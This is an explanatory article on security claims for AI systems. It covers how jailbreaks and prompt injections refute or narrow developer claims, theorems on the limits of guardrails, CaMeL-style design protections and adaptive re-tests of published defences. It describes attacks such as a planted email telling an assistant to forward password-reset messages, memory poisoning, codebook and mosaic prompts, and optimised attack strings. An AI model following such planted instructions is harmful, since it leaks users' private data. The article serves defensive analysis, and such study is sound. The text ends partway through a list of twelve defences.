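# Security claims for newly released AI systems and what later attacks showed

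## What a security claim says and what would refute it

A security claim is a statement by an AI system's developer about which attacks the system resists and how well. Developers make these claims in launch posts, in technical reports called system cards, and sometimes in executives' social media posts. Researchers, hobbyists and other companies then attack the new system, often within days, and some announce that they have succeeded. Whether such an announcement contradicts the developer's claim depends on how the claim is worded, and the two often refer to different attacks.

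### The basic terms

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). It responds to a prompt by repeatedly computing a likely next token and adding it to the text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude use language models. An agent is a system in which a language model takes actions through tools such as email, a browser or code. An agent's failures can therefore go beyond bad text to actions such as sending an email before the user notices the mistake.

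A guardrail is any measure a developer uses to try to stop a model from producing or doing what the developer forbids. Examples include training the model to refuse and adding a classifier, a separate model that inspects inputs or outputs and blocks those it flags as unsafe.

In a jailbreak, the user finds an input that gets the model to do what the developer forbids. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. In a prompt injection, a third party plants text that the model reads and follows against the user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications and an applicant whose CV contains hidden instructions to approve it.

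A red team is a group of people or programs that a developer uses to attack a system and find its weaknesses. A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws within a stated scope, which can be narrow. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that draws out detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish a jailbreak, even a repaired one, without the company's consent. In coordinated disclosure, the usual practice in software security, the finder instead tells the developer privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. When a bounty's secrecy terms prevent publication, successful attacks never reach the public record, so outsiders will undercount them.

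A threat model is the set of stated assumptions about who attacks, with what access and resources, and to what end. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), sorts attackers by what they want, what they control and what they know. They may want to disrupt a system, make it misperform, extract private information or misuse it. Some can only send queries, while others can alter the training data, the model itself, or a document or web page that the model will later read. Their knowledge ranges from full possession of the model's internal parameters to almost none. A developer who has tested only against people typing questions into a chat window has learned very little about attacks by someone who controls a web page that an agent will visit.

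### Five forms of claim

An absolute claim, typically marked by the word "cannot", admits no exceptions, so one counterexample refutes it. Literal examples are hard to find in recent launch material from the large developers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) comes close, stating that the company's model Claude Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities" for cyberattacks. But the word "unique" limits even this claim. To refute it, an attacker has to get something harmful out of the model that other available models could not supply. People retelling a claim use absolutes more readily. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) said the same model's safeguards "prevent everyday coders from using the model to hack infrastructure". People selling protection also use absolutes readily, and David C advises buyers to beware of any product whose makers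 claim to "stop" prompt injection.

A comparative claim ranks a system against others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, as quoted by the newsletter Learn Prompting, called the model "harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes often about prompt injection, reproduced the line under the heading "Still susceptible to prompt injection". Both statements can be true, because even a hundred successful injections against Opus 4.5 wouldn't show that another model is harder to trick. Only a side-by-side test in which a rival did better would refute the claim. The ranking also goes out of date as soon as a competitor releases a more resistant model.

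Measured claims give an attack success rate. Some rates are the share of attempts that succeed. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that new classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate for one of the company's models from 86% to 4.4%, which means about 440 of the 10,000 jailbreaking prompts Anthropic generated got through. Other rates are the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced figures for Claude Opus 5 that put this chance at 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Since the rate for the same model grows tenfold with more attempts, a rate is close to meaningless without the number of attempts. The settings matter as much. The Decoder pointed out that a 0% rate for Opus 5 held only with a feature called Auto Mode switched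 on, which scans incoming data and blocks dangerous actions.

A clearly worse result on the same test would refute a measured claim, while a worse result on a different test usually only narrows the claim to the conditions originally tested. The 10,000 prompts were a static test, meaning a fixed list. An adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to the defence, may have a very different success rate. A low attack success rate should also be reported with the rate of false alarms, because a system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Anthropic reported that refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was within the noise of its sample.

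Effort-based claims report how long people tried to break a system without success. At the launch of Fable 5, according to ITPro, Anthropic cited a bug bounty with "no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". The significance of those hours depends on who spent them, since an hour from a specialist with a working method for an earlier model is worth many from a newcomer. Even if testers find universal jailbreaks at random at a constant rate, 1,000 hours without one rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above one per 333 hours. At exactly that rate, testers would still find none in 1,000 hours about one time in twenty.

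Developers also make claims by design, which rest on something the architecture guarantees whatever the model does. When OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, in October 2025, it offered a logged-out mode in which, as Willison quoted the company, the agent "won't be logged into any of your online accounts without your specific approval". Tricking the agent in that mode does not refute the claim unless the attacker gets it into an account without the user's approval. Design claims deserve more attention than they get, because the protection does not depend on the model's judgment. David C argues for the same emphasis, saying that ordinary, predictable software should limit what the system can do because filters for malicious text will always miss some rewording.

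### From absolute to hedged

Anthropic's security statements became slightly more cautious between 2025 and 2026. In February 2025, the company wrote that its Constitutional Classifiers "may not prevent every universal jailbreak". Its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* went further, predicting that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually and saying that no developer could currently achieve perfect resistance. Anthropic also qualified its boast about Opus 4.5 and prompt injection by admitting that prompt injection was "far from a solved problem".

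OpenAI went further with Atlas and warned its users at launch. In a passage Willison quoted, the company wrote that its measures "don't eliminate every risk" and that users should watch what the agent was doing. Willison's main complaint, in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025), was that the launch post said little else and mostly referred readers to the system card of an older product. A day after the launch, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, published a long post that listed the defences and called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" (Fortune, 2025). Two months later, Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's view that some attacks on AI browsers are likely to persist.

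If a developer predicts that its system will be jailbroken, a later jailbreak doesn't by itself prove the developer wrong, and nothing can if it made no claims at all. When researchers tricked Atlas with hidden text, for example, they confirmed OpenAI's warning. Later attacks can therefore refute only the specific claims in a hedged launch: the rate, the hours, the ranking and the design property.

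### Matching an attack to a claim

Comparing a claim with an attack takes five entries:

- the claim, in the developer's own words;
- its date and scope, including the version of the system and the threat model;
- the attack and its date;
- whether the attack fell within the scope;
- the developer's reply.

An attack refutes a security claim if it does what the developer said would not happen, under the conditions the developer stated. It narrows the claim if the claim still holds, but under fewer conditions or less strongly than a fair reader would have assumed. It is irrelevant to the claim if it concerns something the developer never claimed. For example, Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, and does not try to stop people from extracting it, so a leak of that prompt does not refute a security claim.

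Most disputes about security claims concern their scope. Within days of Fable 5's release, an outside hacker announced a jailbreak and Anthropic denied that it was one, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports. Two rules keep such disputes manageable. First, a scope that the developer specifies only after an attack counts as part of its reply, not the original claim, because otherwise the developer could narrow any claim to exclude the attack. Second, a refuted claim stays refuted after a repair, because the repair creates a new system, about which the developer may make a new claim with a new date.

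An invented example shows how the entries work. On 1 March, a developer announces "no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours". The testers had ordinary chat access and tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. To succeed, they needed a single method that drew detailed answers to all ten.

| | A single forbidden answer | A universal method |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 9 March | 2 April |
| Attack | A student gets a detailed answer to one of the ten questions | Two researchers get all ten answers with one method, after 60 hours |
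| Within scope? | No | Yes |
| Developer's reply | "This is not a universal jailbreak"; blocks the wording | Confirms the finding; retrains the classifier |
| Result | Misses the claim | Refutes the claim |

The student has still shown that the system can give forbidden answers, which some readers may have taken the announcement to rule out. Requiring all ten answers is also the wrong test of security against an attacker who needs only one. Willison raised this objection to a real Anthropic contest with the same rule, arguing that a jailbreak covering some of the questions would still have revealed "concerning gaps".

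The announcement, read literally, only reports past testing, so no later event can make it false. The April result refutes the prediction that readers naturally draw from the announcement, which is that a similar amount of effort would fail again. The researchers succeeded in sixty hours, well below 1,000. If they had needed 5,000 hours, their success would have narrowed the claim by showing a limit to the protection, and the developer could fairly have said that the guardrails made the attack take a lot of work.

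Before publication, Anthropic ran a contest in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get its system to answer ten forbidden questions, for a prize of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then ran a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Nobody got the system to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline.

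The public demonstration produced a universal jailbreak within a week, but this is compatible with the earlier contest, which produced none. If universal jailbreaks turn up about once in 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour contest will end without one roughly 44% of the time. Participants in the demonstration also had advantages that a real attacker would lack. An automatic grader told them how they were doing, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in normal service it could have repaired them. However, the contest tested a prototype that refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. The public attacked its cheaper successor, for which Anthropic had claimed similar robustness based on automated tests. Together, the results support a narrower claim, that the guardrails held for thousands of hours of work before participants broke them.

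### Four outcomes that reports merge

Even a clear refutation of a security claim does not show whether anyone was attacked or harmed. A flaw may exist, someone may have demonstrated it, real attackers may have used it (known as exploitation in the wild), and someone may have suffered harm. Each of these needs its own evidence, because none follows from the one before.

Software security already has a scale for part of this. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, separates flaws with no evidence of exploitation, flaws with a public proof of concept or a well-known method, and flaws for which there is "reliable evidence that the exploit is being used in the wild". CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, uses the same scale and adds that analysts should time-stamp their answers because the state of exploitation changes. The scale does not measure harm, which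 must be recorded separately. A CVE record, an entry in the public list that assigns identifiers to software vulnerabilities, often establishes only that a flaw exists.

Reports on AI systems often blur the difference between a flaw that could be exploited and harm that has occurred. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that keeps a public monitor of AI incidents, filed press coverage of a flaw in OpenAI's Atlas browser as an incident. Its entry, *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025), gives this reason: "The harm is realized as the vulnerability exists and can be exploited". That definition counts the possibility of harm as harm. After the Atlas launch, Fortune described demonstrations in which security researchers manipulated the agent with a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT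 Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) keeps flaws and attacks separate, describing automated red teaming as a way to find flaws "before they’re weaponized in the wild".

Attackers have exploited AI systems in the wild since at least 2016. NIST's documented cases include Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter that year. Tay kept learning from its conversations, users fed it poisoned material, and Microsoft took it down in less than 24 hours. The attackers were people, as they are throughout this subject. An AI system that itself breaks into other systems raises questions about its own conduct, which are separate from how well it resists attack.

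The harm an attack causes doesn't determine whether it refutes a security claim. A laboratory demonstration is enough to refute a claim, even if nobody is hurt. If an attacker steals someone's email through an agent, the harm could be serious, but the theft refutes no claim if the developer had warned that it might happen.

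## Why language models and agents are hard to secure, and what has been proved

Developers have technical reasons for hedging their security claims. The way a language model takes in instructions and learns to refuse gives attackers openings that ordinary software lacks, and these openings are more dangerous when the model is an agent that can act. Several researchers have also tried to prove that no guardrail can be perfect. Their theorems rest on different assumptions, and the best-known one supports a much weaker conclusion than the one reported in headlines.

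### Weak points in the model

A database can keep commands apart from data. A programmer writes the command in advance and leaves a slot for, say, a customer's name, and the database treats whatever arrives in that slot as a name, even if it looks like a command. A language model has no such slot. When a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the software joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the page into one sequence of tokens, and the model computes a likely continuation. Developers can put markers around the page and train the model to ignore commands inside them. But the markers are also tokens, and the model learns how to respond to them from examples, so it may still follow a command inside them.

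The same openness makes language models useful. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, point out that people want models to interpret unfamiliar instructions and arguments, so restricting what may influence a model can also restrict what the model helps them discover. For example, a user who shows an assistant her manager's email and types "do what this says" wants the assistant to treat that data as instructions.

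Language models also accept far too many possible inputs to test them all. A program that expects a date can reject everything else, while a chatbot accepts any text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 sequences of twenty tokens. Most are gibberish, but testers can try only a tiny fraction of the meaningful ones and have to assume that the rest will produce similar results. Many requests are also ambiguous. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the example of a request to show how people break the encryption systems that banks use. It could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief, and the words alone may not show which. Attackers exploit this ambiguity by changing the wording, tone or fictional setting of a request while keeping its aim.

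Models also learn to refuse from examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people compare or score a model's responses, and training makes the preferred responses more likely. The trained model then usually declines requests that resemble the ones it learned to decline, but no built-in rule forces it to. Further training, called fine-tuning, can weaken this tendency. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) cites a Stanford laboratory's finding that fine-tuning attacks bypassed the guardrails of Claude Haiku in 72% of cases and of GPT-4o in 57%. These attacks require access to training, which a chat window doesn't provide.

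### What an agent adds

An agent usually works with its user's permissions, so if the user can read contracts, send email and approve payments, the agent often can too. The mail server can't distinguish a message the user wanted from one prompted by text on a web page. Security engineers call a program like this agent a confused deputy, because someone without authority can get it to use the authority it has. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that harm can come from a combination of individually permitted actions. A check that examines one action at a time would allow both reading a file and sending a message, even when the combination is harmful.

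Memory makes delayed attacks possible. An agent that keeps notes between sessions may save a sentence planted by an attacker and act on it weeks later in an unrelated task, when nobody connects the two. Chu lists a case of this kind among "production incidents", but describes only what a document with planted text can do and names no victim. The evidence that attackers can plant text in memory is better. In MINJA, a 2025 attack that Chu covers, attackers who could only send the agent queries got their entries into its memory 98.2% of the time. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey of 116 papers tested attacks that act across sessions, so a buyer can't use a low attack success rate on one of them to judge the risk of delayed attacks.

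Connectors, which link an agent to outside services, let attackers plant text in more places and trigger more actions with it. Attackers can even hide instructions in a tool's description, which the agent reads when deciding which tool to use. In a system of several agents, one compromised agent can pass an attacker's instructions to others that trust it.

Developers also keep updating the model, rewriting the system prompt and adding tools, and any of these changes can alter behaviour that testers had already checked. Since the same parameters produce all of a model's responses, training that fixes one failure can introduce another. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-manager company 1Password, told Help Net Security that each such change should automatically trigger a set of attack tests. These would catch the return of old failures, but they would still be static tests.

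### An email assistant and the lethal trifecta

Suppose an assistant can read its user's private mail, including messages from strangers, and can send email. A stranger sends the user a message asking the assistant to find any password-reset emails and forward them. When the user asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant's software puts the stranger's text into the same input as the user's request. The model follows the stranger's instructions, and the assistant forwards the emails with the user's full permissions, without anyone breaking a password or exploiting a bug in the mail server.

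In 2025, Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the three things this theft requires: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

If the assistant has no access to private mail, it may still follow the stranger's instructions, but it has nothing worth stealing. If the developer keeps strangers' messages away from the assistant, it never receives the instructions. If the assistant can't send anything out, it may find the password-reset messages and copy them into its summary, but only the user will read them. All three remedies are protections by design because none depends on the model recognising an attack.

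Each remedy, however, limits what the assistant can do and is harder to apply than it looks. An email assistant that can't read private mail is of little use. Blocking strangers' messages fails as soon as a trusted colleague forwards one. Removing the "send" button may not stop data from leaving, because opening a link or loading an image from an outside server can also send data out. An assistant with memory might also save a stranger's text in one session and gain access to private mail in the next, so the developer has to keep the three conditions from combining for as long as that memory lasts.

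Breaking the trifecta prevents data theft but not other attacks. Even if an assistant cannot send data out, an attacker can still make it delete mail or give its user a false summary.

### Vassilev's Gödel argument

In a paper published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, tried to prove that guardrails must fail. He summarised the result in NIST's announcement as "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

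Vassilev's proof extends a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any consistent set of rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin about the length of computer programs. A very short program can print a million zeros, but some strings can't be printed by any program much shorter than the string itself. Chaitin showed that a fixed system of proof can't prove that any particular string needs a program longer than a certain limit, although infinitely many strings do.

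In the 2025 preprint, Vassilev considers an ideal AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy blocks some of those prompts, and a checker verifies proofs of statements about them. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt with harmless text and it remains a prompt the policy should block.
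2. Pick a large number n. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each prints at most one prompt, so infinitely many blocked prompts have no program that short.
3. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of this for some blocked prompt. A program could then search through all blocked prompts and all proofs, and print the first prompt for which it found such a proof. The search program's length grows only with the logarithm of n.
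4. For a large enough n, the search program is shorter than n, yet it prints a prompt that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so some true statements of this form have no proof that the checker can verify.

The argument so far follows Chaitin and works, but it does not support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and jailbreak the system. The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, not about whether the prompt gets past the guardrails. A filter can block a prompt without finding the shortest program that prints it. The prompts in the proof are, by definition, ones that the policy blocks.

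A system that refuses every prompt shows the gap. It blocks infinitely many prompts, so all four steps apply to it, and some truths about program length remain unprovable, yet no prompt can break it. Vassilev does not discuss this case. He could reply that such a system isn't aligned, because his definition of alignment also requires the system to process acceptable prompts. But the proof never uses that requirement, so it applies to a system that refuses everything just as it does to a useful one.

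No real system accepts prompts of unlimited length, so Vassilev adds a theorem for prompts of limited length. It has the same gap and another problem. If n is large enough, programs of that length can print every prompt that fits in the system, so the statement about program length is false for every such prompt. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker can't prove the statement, but failing to prove a false statement is not a limitation. He also stresses that adversarial prompts far outnumber a system's guardrails, but one guardrail can block any number of prompts.

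For a finite system, someone could in principle list every possible prompt with the correct verdict beside it, but Vassilev rightly says that no organisation has the resources to go through them all. This is a strong practical argument, and his broader claim may well be true of every useful chatbot. The size and ambiguity of language and the history of successful attacks support that claim, while Gödel's results add very little support.

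### What a perfect filter would have to decide

Amer and colleagues prove a more careful result about filters on a model's outputs, which they call guards. They distinguish two requirements that Vassilev's proof treats as one. A perfect guard must be both sound, meaning it blocks every forbidden output, and permissive, meaning it lets through every permitted one. A guard can meet the first requirement by blocking everything or the second by blocking nothing.

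If the model can produce every finite string of text, a perfect guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always work out in a finite time whether a given output breaks the policy. This is because a perfect guard would itself be such a program, and the developer could use any such program as the guard.

Some policies are decidable. For example, a program can easily check whether a text contains a phrase from a list. A policy against programs that would do something harmful when run is undecidable. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program runs an arbitrary calculation and deletes the user's files only if the calculation ends. To judge whether any such program is harmful, a guard would have to determine whether its calculation ends, which is Turing's problem. Under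 such a policy, any guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

Amer and colleagues state two limits to this result. First, real models produce outputs of limited length, and for any fixed maximum length a perfect guard exists in principle, though no general method can construct it from that maximum alone. Second, a guard can make infinitely many errors and still err rarely. For any fixed pattern of ordinary use and any target rate above zero, some guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks less than that share of the permitted ones.

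A low average error gives little assurance of security, though, because attackers do not follow the pattern of ordinary use. If one use in 1,000 is hostile, one in ten hostile uses succeeds, and each success costs at least £50,000, the expected loss is at least £5 per use, however well the guard handles ordinary use.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had already used Turing-style undecidability to argue against filters, but they acknowledged that it does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. They therefore added a theorem for outputs of limited length. They assumed that the model can transform its output in any way the user requests, such as by writing it in code, and that a forbidden text remains forbidden in code if the recipient can decode it.

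Glukhov and colleagues conclude that an output filter has to allow everything or forbid everything, because a codebook can pair forbidden texts with allowed ones. If the model follows a codebook that the user knows, it can output a harmless sentence that the user decodes into a dangerous answer. The filter can't determine which codebooks a user has, so any allowed output might stand for a forbidden one. Unlike Vassilev's theorem, theirs explicitly allows for a system that refuses everything.

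This is a worst-case result that rests on demanding premises. Models make mistakes with complicated encodings, although they make fewer when they can run programs. An attacker seldom knows in advance which outputs the filter will allow. The strict result also covers only filters that inspect the output alone, and a filter that also receives the user's request might detect that it asks for an encoding. The proof treats any output that could be disguised forbidden content as forbidden, whereas a developer may reasonably accept a very small chance that an output is disguised.

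Glukhov and colleagues describe another difficulty, which they call mosaic prompts. A user could request the harmless parts of a malicious program in separate conversations and then assemble them. A filter that checks one conversation at a time would not catch this. But the user has to know how the parts fit together, and in some cases that may be most of what the user was missing. They recommend access controls, borrowed from computer security, that limit what untrusted users and texts can reach.

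### How a prompt can revive rare behaviour

Filters aside, the model itself might be trained so well that it almost never misbehaves. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask whether "almost never" is enough. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one that behaves well and one that behaves badly. The bad source has a small starting weight, α, so the model's overall distribution is

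P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

where P₋ is the bad source and P₊ the good one. A prompt changes the weights. If the text so far is much more typical of the bad source, the model's continuation will increasingly resemble that source too.

The theorem needs two further premises. The bad source must behave badly on average whatever prompt it receives, and the two sources must remain distinguishable however long the text becomes. A number β measures the second property. Each sentence typical of the bad source multiplies the odds in its favour by roughly e^β. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of

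(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences can then bring the model's average behaviour to within ε of the bad source's guaranteed level of badness, or below it.

Their experiments suggest a log 1/α between 18 and 30 and a β between 5 and 20. With values of 20 and 10, for example, the bad source starts with a weight of about one in 500 million, and each sentence multiplies its odds by about 22,000. The two sources have roughly equal weight after two sentences, and the bad one has nearly all the weight after three. For an ε of 0.01, the formula gives 2.6 sentences. Making the bad source a thousand times rarer would add only 0.7 of a sentence.

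Having the model write 1,000 responses and showing the user only the best-behaved one also adds just 0.7 of a sentence to the prompt an attacker needs. Standing instructions to behave well do more, because the prompt needed to overcome them grows in proportion to their length. Refusals during a conversation help in the same way, by adding well-behaved text to it.

Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B chat, an openly available model. They couldn't extract a bad source from the model, so they trained a copy to behave badly and prompted the original with text from the copy. The original's behaviour shifted after a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicted, and a default aligning prompt delayed the shift by about one sentence. They tested traits such as disagreeableness, which are much milder than helping someone build a weapon.

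Wolf and colleagues also describe their result as covering any behaviour that keeps some probability, which is broader than the theorem. The theorem assumes that bad behaviour comes from a separate source that stays bad under every prompt, and a rare behaviour may not. The theorem concerns only the next sentence, so it doesn't guarantee a long and accurate set of instructions, and it doesn't cover a separate classifier that blocks the prompt or the response. It also doesn't apply when α is zero, as it would be if training removed the bad source completely or if the model always refused. Still, the result plausibly explains why making bad behaviour rare in tests does so little to stop someone who is looking for it.

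### Existing is not the same as findable

Proofs of this kind show at most that a jailbreak exists. Security depends on how much work it takes to find one, which none of these theorems establishes. Passwords are useful even though every password-protected account has a string that opens it, because the string can take a lot of work to find.

Wolf and colleagues come closest to measuring how hard an attack is, because their formula gives the length of a prompt. But even a three-sentence prompt could be hard to find among all the possible ones. They found theirs easily because they could retrain a copy of the model, which outsiders can't do when a developer keeps the model's parameters private. Amer and colleagues state that their theorem does not settle how likely a successful attack is or how much effort it takes. They also cite work by Ball and others showing that, under standard kinds of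 cryptographic assumption, a defender may have no efficient filter even where a perfect one exists.

Independently of his proof, Vassilev recommends constant red teaming, updates against every newly discovered attack, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal, he told NIST, is a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". His proof contains no method for finding a prompt that works, so defenders can still make the search harder.

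This is a sensible goal, but developers can't reach it once and for all. Vassilev notes that when attackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually soon exploits it in others that share it. An attacker who can reuse a jailbreak against twenty companies can afford to spend far more on finding it than an attacker with one target. The right level of protection also depends on how much an attacker could gain, so a defence that makes theft from an ordinary inbox unprofitable may be much too weak for a bank. The continuous updates that Vassilev recommends also bring back the problem of changed behaviour, so developers need to budget for retesting as well as repairs.

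### CaMeL and guarantees by design

Some protections come with guarantees. Amer and colleagues prove that software can perfectly enforce a ban on named actions if it observes every action and can stop each one before it happens. It doesn't have to predict what a program will do or understand why. For example, if the ban covers sending files to outside addresses, the software blocks every attempt to do so. But when the harm depends on what a message means, the software has to judge the text, which is a hard problem.

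CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, applies similar thinking to prompt injection. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use one model for planning and another for reading untrusted text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its main parts. A "privileged" model receives the user's request and writes a plan. A "quarantined" model handles untrusted data and has no access to tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and checks a security policy before every tool call.

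Suppose the user asks the email assistant to summarise today's messages and send the summary to a colleague called Priya. Without reading the messages, the privileged model writes a short program that fetches them, has the quarantined model summarise them, looks up Priya's address in the user's contacts and sends the result. When the quarantined model reaches the stranger's instruction to forward password-reset messages, it may well be fooled, but it can only return text. CaMeL's interpreter stores that text as the summary and continues with the original plan, much as a database treats whatever fills a query's slot as data rather than as a command.

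A fixed plan isn't enough, because an attacker could still change the information the plan uses. If the user asks the assistant to send a document to the address in a particular email, the attacker might try to substitute another address. CaMeL therefore labels every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that each label records where the value came from and who may read it. The interpreter can then block a private document from being sent to an address that came from an untrusted message.

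CaMeL guarantees that planted text can't add steps to the plan or send data where the policy forbids it, as long as the interpreter works correctly and controls every route out. It doesn't guarantee that the text is true, so the stranger's message can still make the summary say that a meeting has moved or that a supplier has new bank details, and Priya may believe it. Someone also has to write the policies, and a policy that allows too much will permit a theft even when the software works correctly. CaMeL also doesn't protect against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, because it trusts the user's request.

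According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure on AgentDojo than three simpler defences, including limiting the available tools and marking untrusted text. The few attacks that still succeeded do not necessarily contradict CaMeL's guarantee, because an attack can succeed by changing the content of an answer without changing the plan.

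The assistant completes fewer tasks with CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls this reduction "comparatively modest" and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code, while *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes task performance as comparable. The share of tasks completed would be more informative than either description, but even an exact share on AgentDojo would only roughly indicate how well the assistant would work for a particular user. Much depends on how often the assistant has to read something before it can decide what to do. It can easily summarise the manager's email, but to follow the email's instructions it would have to base its plan on text that CaMeL keeps away from the planner.

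## Published defences re-tested by stronger attackers

The proofs don't show how much work it takes to find an attack that a defence misses. Researchers can measure this by attacking a published defence again with a method built to beat it. They first tested defences for image-recognition programs, and later those for language models. Nearly every defence they chose failed, but they mostly left out defences that offer guarantees by design.

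### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

An image classifier assigns a picture to a category such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker can often make it choose the wrong category by altering the picture so slightly that people see no difference. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for detecting such pictures and defeated all of them. Five gave no extra protection against attacks designed to evade them, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector caught 98.5% of altered pictures of handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it, but an attack designed to evade it succeeded every time and altered the pictures only about 10% more.

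A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each defence's developers claimed it withstood attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the nine made it hard for an attacker to calculate which small change to a picture would help most. Athalye and colleagues found ways to estimate this anyway, and beat six of the seven completely and the other partially. The remaining two used adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacks generated during training. One of these still classified 47% of attacked pictures correctly, and its developers' claims held up.

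By 2020, developers were testing nearly all new defences with their own adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they picked from three conferences. Developers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own. A developer's statement that a defence passed an adaptive test therefore means little unless readers can see how hard the developer tried to break it.

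### Eight defences for agents

Researchers who moved on to language models often went back to testing defences against fixed lists of attacks. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, re-tested eight defences on agents built from two small, openly available models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Three defences were detectors. Four changed the agent's input, for example by warning the agent about planted instructions or by rephrasing outside text before it reached the agent. The eighth retrained the model on examples of resisted attacks. Half of the 100 test cases were aimed at direct harm, such as an unauthorised payment, and half at stealing data.

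Researchers re-tested the defences by adding a string of text to each planted instruction. A program had optimised the string to make the agent use the attacker's tool and, where necessary, to evade a detector. The attacks then succeeded in more than 50% of cases against every defence. Before the strings were added, retraining had cut the success rate on the Vicuna agent from 56% to 12%. On the Llama agent, plain planted instructions had worked only 9% of the time even without a defence. The defences probably didn't weaken the Llama agent, since an optimised string should beat an undefended agent too.

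Attack strings optimised against an undefended Llama agent succeeded in 8% of cases when the agent had a rephrasing step, while strings optimised to account for that step succeeded in 54%. The attacker had full access to the model both times, so most of the difference comes from taking the defence into account.

Zhan and colleagues assumed an attacker who could inspect the model, the defence and the exact prompts, which few outsiders can do with a commercial product. They also tested each defence alone and didn't measure how much it interfered with ordinary use.

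### Twelve defences, four kinds of attacker

The largest re-test so far is by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. It later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a major security conference, where Nasr and colleagues listed employers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked twelve defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection:

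- **Prompting.** Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a prompt that a program has optimised to prevent jailbreaks.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are classifiers that screen text.
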